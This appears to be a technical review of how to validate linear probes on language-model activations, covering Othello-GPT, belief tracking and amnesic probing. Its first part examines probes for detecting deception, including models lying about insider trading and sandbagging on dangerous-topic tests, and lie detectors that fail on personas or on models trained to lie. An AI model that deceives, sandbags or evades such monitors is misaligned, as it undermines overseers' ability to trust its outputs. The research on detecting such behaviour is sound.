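*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations for pairs of prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. Both continue with the same true fact, so the training data contain no actual deception. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that each sentence could still have ended in a lie, and used the layer 22 activation at every remaining token as a training example.

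They then applied the probe to replies the model had written itself:

| Scenario | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Reporting a trade based on inside information | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Answering a manager's follow-up question about that trade | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Deliberately failing test questions on dangerous topics (sandbagging) | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

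Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that their probe flagged 1% of replies to unrelated everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. But if one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the flagged replies would be deceptive.

Chance is unlikely to explain the probe's success in four scenarios so different from the training data. The comparison with Alpaca's everyday requests is weaker evidence, because only the deceptive replies come from stories about lying. The probe also often flagged honest replies in the same scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it probably responds in part to whether a scenario is related to deception. The catch rate is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Two layers later, it fell to nearly zero in both trading scenarios, although the probe still separated honest from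 deceptive replies reasonably well.

The AUROCs are more convincing because they compare replies within one scenario, but the honest and deceptive replies also differ in their text. For example, an honest trading report discloses the inside information and a deceptive one leaves it out. GPT-4o assigned most of the labels by reading the replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say the deception is generally obvious from the full transcript.

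The value of a text-only baseline here depends on its training data. A word-count classifier trained on the same prompt pairs would learn little more than the words "honest" and "dishonest", and would probably do poorly on trading reports. One trained on the trading reports might do as well as the probe. If the probe beat the first classifier, that would show that it carries over a more general idea of deception, but it would have to beat the second to show that it adds information beyond the transcript, which matters more for catching a model that hides its deception well.

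The sandbagging result is also confounded by topic. The instructions tell the model to fail questions on dangerous science and to answer general ones correctly, so the topic nearly determines the label, and a probe that detected only the topic could score very well. Asking the same dangerous questions with and without the instruction to sandbag would remove this confound.

Researchers could build a null distribution with little compute by swapping the labels within randomly chosen training pairs and choosing the layer again each time. The AUROCs of the resulting probes might spread widely around 0.5, because replies that differ in wording differ along many directions in activation space.

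### Personas and models trained to lie

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published lie-detection probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. This comparison is more informative because a probe can't succeed just by recognising the persona from the prompt.

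*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that judges the written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four tended to do better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. Cooney also trained 13 models to lie and checked from their reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they told users. The probes and the probability classifier did much worse on these models. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

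An important control is to check whether a model trained to lie still represents its false answers as false. If it has come to represent them as correct, a truth probe that does not flag them is working properly. According to a summary of *Did you lie?*, most existing models trained to lie fail this check, so older results on them are hard to interpret, whether the probe appeared to succeed or fail.

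A model can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some do this reliably. A probe for falsehood is not designed to detect such deception, even if it outperforms every baseline.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing truth probes rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes. A two-class probe must classify every statement as true or false, including statements about which the model has no information.

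Together, these studies support the narrow claim that linear probes can separate honest from deceptive replies in a range of scenarios that resemble following instructions to lie. They do not yet support confident statements about what a particular model believes.

### The position on an Othello board

Othello-GPT is a transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports that the original 2023 study found a nonlinear representation of the board and used interventions to test its role. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work recovered the board with linear probes under specific choices of labels, and extended the approach to chess and to properties such as a player's rating.

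Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on the choice of labels. Suppose a network's activations record whether each disc on a game board belongs to the player about to move. Whether a disc is black is then the XOR of this and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't compute. The probe would succeed if the labels were "mine" and "theirs". A failed linear probe for colour would therefore be poor evidence that the network doesn't represent the board.

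A high score needs an equally careful baseline, because much of an Othello board can be worked out from the move list. Every move fills one square and no disc leaves the board, so the moves played so far determine which squares are empty. Only the colours are hard to track, because a move can flip many discs at once. Averaged over a game of 60 moves, about 34 of the 64 squares are full. A probe that reads which squares are occupied and guesses the colours gets about 17 squares wrong, so its accuracy is 73%.

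A randomly initialised network preserves the identity of the moves, so a probe on it could come close to 73% accuracy without the network having learned any Othello. This makes it a much better baseline than guessing among three labels, which would give 33%. Accuracy clearly above 73% would be evidence that a trained network has learned something about the game, especially if it holds for discs that have changed colour since they were placed.

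### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a state that nobody sees. At each step it emits a symbol that depends on the state and then moves to a new state. An observer who knows the rules can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. If Aᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from state i to state j, the update is

new belief in j ∝ P(symbol | j) × Σᵢ (old belief in i) × Aᵢⱼ

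Dai and colleagues gave sequences of such symbols to ordinary language models without further training. The models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer. They also fitted ridge regressions to predict the belief from Qwen3-1.7B's activations, using only the k directions along which the activations varied most. On a process with three hidden states and k = 243, the regressions recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward.

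As a null, they shuffled the beliefs among the training examples, refitted the probe and scored it on unshuffled test data. Limiting the number of directions already leaves little room for chance fits. Each experiment had about 3,300 training sequences. Even with one example per sequence, an unpenalised fit to noise would have an average training R² of 0.002 with 8 directions, 0.07 with 243 and 0.63 with all 2,048 dimensions. Because the reported scores come from held-out sequences, chance is not a serious explanation for them.

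The input is a better baseline. A belief is a fixed function of the symbols, and older symbols soon have little effect on it. In the three-state process, the effect of an earlier state shrinks by about a quarter with each step, leaving roughly 6% after ten steps. A probe given the last ten symbols might therefore approximate the belief closely. The probe on activations works from layer 1 onward, which also suggests that little computation is needed.

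Shuffling the beliefs cannot detect when a probe scores well just by reading recent symbols from the activations. A regression on the most recent symbols would be a natural text-only baseline, and an untrained Qwen would show how much of the score comes from the architecture. Both would be most informative on processes with noisy symbols and slowly changing states, where a good belief has to combine evidence from many symbols. Where the latest symbol nearly reveals the state, a high R² is very weak evidence that the model tracks beliefs.

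### Paths a model did not choose

Sion's study from November 2026 tested whether a model represents the consequences of an option it rejects. Each prompt described a small maze with two first moves, A and B, leading to separate branches with different rewards. Gemma-4-31B-it had to answer A or B. From the activation just before the answer, a probe then predicted which of six candidate states lay two steps along the rejected branch.

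Sion first found that the original target was useless. The target was the final state of the rejected branch, and in all 300 pilot mazes that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A reader who understood nothing about paths could have picked it out by looking for the smallest number.

For the main test, Sion fixed the hypothesis, probe and baselines in advance and opened the test data once. The test used 293 pairs of mazes that differed in the rejected branch, and the probe had to be right on both mazes in a pair.

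| Method | Both mazes right |
|---|---|
| Independent guesses among six candidates | 2.8% |
| Probe | 2.0% |
| Probe trained on permuted targets (best of three) | 2.0% |
| Average of the prompt's word embeddings | 0.0% |
| Simple text features and the model's choice of A or B | 19.5% |

The hypothesis required the probe to beat four baselines, but it beat only the average of the word embeddings. The probe scored 17 points below the text features (interval 13 to 22).

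The score of Sion's main probe matched that of permuted targets, which could mean either that the activations lack the information or that the probe can't read it. Distinguishing these requires a positive control, a version of the experiment in which the information is certainly present. The main probe failed this test because it could not reliably name states that the prompt had spelled out, although simple linear probes could read the model's choice almost perfectly. The main probe matched the activation to an embedding of each state's name taken out of context, and the names were arbitrary.

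Replacing those embeddings with activations from the position where the model read each name raised the score to 69%. But each maze had only two states at the relevant depth, and a control that identified the state on the chosen branch and picked the other one scored 82%. The increase to 69% was therefore not specific evidence about the rejected path.

Sion then built pairs of mazes in which the choice, the candidate names and their activations were identical, but the correct answer switched. Any method that uses only those identical parts must give the same answer to both mazes, so it gets exactly one right.

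Sion had planned to count the pairs of mazes with both answers right and compare their share with a chance level of 25%, which can be too low. A probe's answers can switch between the two mazes for reasons unrelated to the correct path. Such a probe gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half, so it scores 50% without any information about the path. In a simulation of this case, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion switched to accuracy on single mazes, with 50% as chance, and grouped related mazes when computing p-values.

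With more data and a better layer, the probe passed its positive controls. It identified the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 89% accuracy, and how that branch continued with 76% accuracy. For the rejected branch, its accuracy was 52.1% (interval 48.0% to 55.7%, p = 0.18).

This negative result is much more useful than the earlier one, because the probe demonstrably worked on similar information. It makes a large, easily readable signal at that layer and position unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of mazes would have only a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of two points, and decided not to run it.

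### The claims side by side

The table adds six claims from earlier sections. The last column lists unsettled comparisons, including some that the main studies did not run.

| Claim | Passed | Failed or weakened | Not run or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models represent the truth of simple statements | Transfer between topics; text-only and shuffled-network baselines on city statements | Probes trained without negation fail on "not"; wording alone solves "larger than" | Truth against common belief; more than one shuffled network |
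| CCS finds knowledge without labels | Good accuracy on ordinary film reviews | Random words and a character's opinion | How to recognise truth without labels |
| Probes detect deception | Transfer to four new scenarios | Alarms on honest replies; several probes fail on personas or on models trained to lie | Shuffled training pairs; sandbagging with topic held constant |
| Othello-GPT tracks the board | Linear decoding with suitable labels | Linear probes can fail with other labels | Margin over the 73% available from the move list |
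| Models track beliefs about hidden states | Held-out sequences leave little room for chance | Recent symbols may give the belief away | Regression on recent symbols; untrained network |
| Models represent paths they reject | Positive controls, after a redesign | Permuted targets and text features in the main test | Small effects |
| BERT learned sentiment | Guessing | Random networks did as well | More reviews or a stronger penalty |
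| BERT learned parts of speech | Random networks, in the middle layers | Random networks, in the other layers | How much context adds to word identity |
| Pythia maps places | Random layers on trained embeddings | Embeddings alone reach an R² of 0.45 | A fully random network |
| Activations predict correct medical answers | Shuffled labels, even at the best layer | Lower scores on new question sets | How much the question's wording explains |
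| Models encode grammaticality | Shuffled labels, by at least five points | Sentence positions before the error show no effect, as expected | Margin over untrained networks |
| Activations reveal contaminated benchmarks | None convincingly | Dates and wording explain the older results; four controlled tests found nothing significant | Small effects |

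## Does passing every baseline show that the model uses the information?

Passing every baseline does not show that the model uses the information. The baselines in the earlier sections compare one score with another, and none of them changes what the network does. A probe that passes them all shows that the information can be read from the activations, and perhaps that the model computed it from the text, but later layers may still not use it.

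### Networks that keep what they don't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which one property of the sentences was useless for the task, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network answer. A comparison network got the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They did the same for whether the subject or the object was singular.

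The probes had one hidden layer, and guessing would score 50%. The words that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising them would not help. These are the results for a network that averages its states over the sentence:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, no pretrained word vectors | Constant, no pretrained word vectors |
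|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless hardly changed how well a probe could read it. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but some remained without them.

The filtering was imperfect, since its tense labels matched the probing benchmark's on only 89% of sentences. A synthetic task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to say whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less information about the "c".

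A strong text-only baseline would probably have revealed the problem in the tense example, since a network that only adds up word vectors also scored 82%. But no baseline of that kind could show whether the probed network used tense. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find that out.

### Deleting the probe's direction

The usual intervention removes the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

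h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The old probe now gives every example the same score. Researchers then run the remaining layers as usual on h′ and measure how much the output changes. Many read a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

A large drop in accuracy can mislead because any deletion may do damage, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, compared each deletion with the removal of equally many random directions. They deleted directions from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT then predicted a hidden word correctly. To remove a property, they used iterative nullspace projection. They fitted a linear classifier, deleted its directions, and repeated this on what was left until a classifier scored within a percentage point of always giving the most common label.

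Without any deletion, BERT got 57% to 58% of the words right.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right afterwards | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% (11.4%) | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3% (13.2%) | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4% (31.8%) | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
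| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The result for grammatical relations doesn't show whether the model uses them. Removing 820 random directions does exactly as much damage, because there are only 768 dimensions to remove. Without this control, shown in the last column, grammatical relations would look like the most important property in the table. The 12-tag result is much better evidence of use. The start of a phrase is easy to read from the activations but seems to matter little at this layer, since removing it lowers the score by less than a point.

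The control can also be too harsh. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment with the words visible. For the 45 tags, the original study had removed 585 directions, which did far more damage than random removal (12% of words right, against 56% for random removal). The rerun had to remove 765 directions, and random removal did more damage (5% of words right, against 15% for targeted removal).

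Fitted directions overlap much more than random ones. In the rerun with hidden words, removing 900 fitted directions removed only 440 independent dimensions, whereas 900 random directions are enough to remove all 768. A gentler method that removes just one direction per tag gave a clear result. With the words visible, it reduced accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 94%.

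When a deletion removes only a few directions from a wide layer, random directions may instead be too weak a baseline. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, removed ten directions associated with language from Qwen2.5-7B's activations on maths problems in eleven languages. The accuracy of an existing language probe fell from 100% to 36%, while removing ten random directions had no effect. But removing ten directions chosen only for their high variance, without language labels, also lowered it to 36%. The experiment measured a probe's accuracy, not the model's answers, but a behavioural test could go wrong in the same way. A better control removes directions with about as much variance as the fitted ones.

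### Refitting the probe

A deletion that changes nothing is just as hard to interpret, because the information may still be there. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this by fitting a new probe to the activations after the deletion. The study trained small networks on three tasks, each of which requires an answer after every symbol:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
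- Bracket depth: how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.
- S3: the order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations, with six possible orders.

Jiang used five architectures, including transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, which carry a running state instead of using attention. Each network had four layers of 128 dimensions, and Jiang trained four copies of each architecture for each task, making 60 networks. The probes read the quantity that the networks had to output, so we know that the networks need it somewhere. This makes the experiment a good test of the method.

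After Jiang deleted one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. A parity probe on a Mamba model, for example, went from 98.7% to 98.8%. Refitted probes still recovered accuracy when Jiang deleted all the directions the original probe used (up to ten for bracket depth).

The effect on behaviour varied a lot. On parity and S3, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. The usual reading of such a small drop would be that the networks did not need the parity information, even though parity was what they had to report. On bracket depth, the same kind of deletion removed close to a third of a transformer's accuracy, though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

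Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to remove up to 100 directions, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The last two columns show the share of above-chance accuracy that the networks lost, averaged over four copies.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe afterwards (chance) | Loss, fitted directions | Loss, random directions |
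|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% (50%) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 97% | 4% |
| S3, LSTM | 100 | 56% (17%) | 93% | 0% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |

On parity and S3, the loss was between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, so the near-zero effects of deleting one direction were false negatives. For bracket depth, 100 directions is too many for a fair comparison. When 32 were deleted, the transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

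The exception was Mamba on parity, which lost 46% on average. In one copy, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy, but the network still solved the task. The network may have encoded parity in a nonlinear form, which linear erasure doesn't remove.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Deleting one direction had little effect on their parity accuracy, but deleting up to 256 reduced their above-chance accuracy by 71% and 89% respectively, compared with 1% to 2% for random directions. These figures are averages over copies whose results varied widely, and most of the erasures were incomplete.

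Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one from a single deletion shows whether a model needs the information. The argument seems stronger for small drops. If deleting one direction does far more damage than deleting others with similar variance, later layers were probably using that direction, even if another copy of the information remains elsewhere. In Jiang's own control, deleting the matched directions caused a drop of at most 0.4%. A large drop can therefore be evidence that the model uses the information, though it doesn't show that the model needs it.

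A study of a related bracket task shows why a small drop in accuracy needs to be checked by refitting the probe. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next bracket. Removing eight directions that encode the distance between brackets lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. They conclude that the model does not need this information in its activations, but they do not report refitting the probe, so the distance may have remained readable. They also found that removing the same kind of directions from the vectors that determine attention greatly reduced attention to the matching bracket, which suggests that the model uses them there.

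### Why so many directions predict the same label

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers cannot achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Deleting the difference between the two class averages is therefore enough to hide a yes-or-no label from linear probes. Deleting any other single direction leaves some of that difference, which a new probe can use.

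In Jiang's example, a network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Deleting the direction the probe reads leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. Deleting the diagonal direction (1, 1), which is the difference between the class averages, would erase both copies.

A logistic-regression probe rarely points exactly along this difference, because its weights also depend on which directions are noisy. This probably explains much of Jiang's result, since the probes had only 128 inputs and, in one case, 64,000 training examples. It also means that we can't infer how many copies of the information the network keeps from the number of directions removed. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one deletion along the difference in averages protected a label about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method.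 Repeating Jiang's parity test with that single deletion would show how much of the damage came from losing the parity and how much from losing the other information in the removed directions.

Chance fit makes the problem much worse when there are few labels and many dimensions. In the Gaussian model from the planning example, the direction of a probe trained on 300 statements has a cosine of only about 0.26 with the true direction. Deleting the probe's direction leaves 97% of the true difference, so the best possible probe's accuracy falls only from 84% to 83%. A model that relied on the true direction would hardly be affected. Even after deleting a direction fitted to 10,000 statements, the best possible probe would score about 70%. A null result from deleting the direction of a probe fitted to a few hundred labels is therefore almost no evidence that the model ignores the information.

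The refit needs fresh data for the same reason. If the team deletes the difference between its training averages and refits on the same statements, the new probe will find nothing because those averages are now equal, even though the true averages can still differ.

Erasing a label at one layer may also fail to remove it from the network. Elazar and colleagues kept the words visible and removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, but probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related problem, in which other pathways compensate for the deleted one and behaviour stays the same.

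### When it is enough to read the information

Someone who wants to predict a model's errors doesn't need to show that the model uses the information. If a probe on medical questions reliably flags wrong answers in new data, it is useful whether or not the model acts on the signal. A deception monitor likewise needs activations that differ when the model deceives, and those differences can be side effects. Such a probe should still beat a text classifier, which takes less compute to run. Ravichander and colleagues also see a use for probes when people plan to reuse a network's activations for another task, since what the activations contain then matters more than how it got there.

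Claims about mechanism need evidence beyond passing baselines. To say, for example, that a model refuses a request because it represents the request as harmful, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the refusals change. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised. The signal carried over to new prompts, but its direction did not reliably control how much risk the model took.

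Other directions pass such tests. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. In 19 instruction-tuned models, deleting one fitted direction across a band of layers left at most 15% of the influence on held-out pairs of questions, while deleting a random direction left at least 75%. This is good evidence that the models use the direction, although a control direction with matched variance would make it stronger.

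Whether a model uses the information can also matter for a monitor in the long run. If the model doesn't rely on the signal that a probe reads, further training could remove the signal without hurting the model's performance, so the probe would need retesting after each update.
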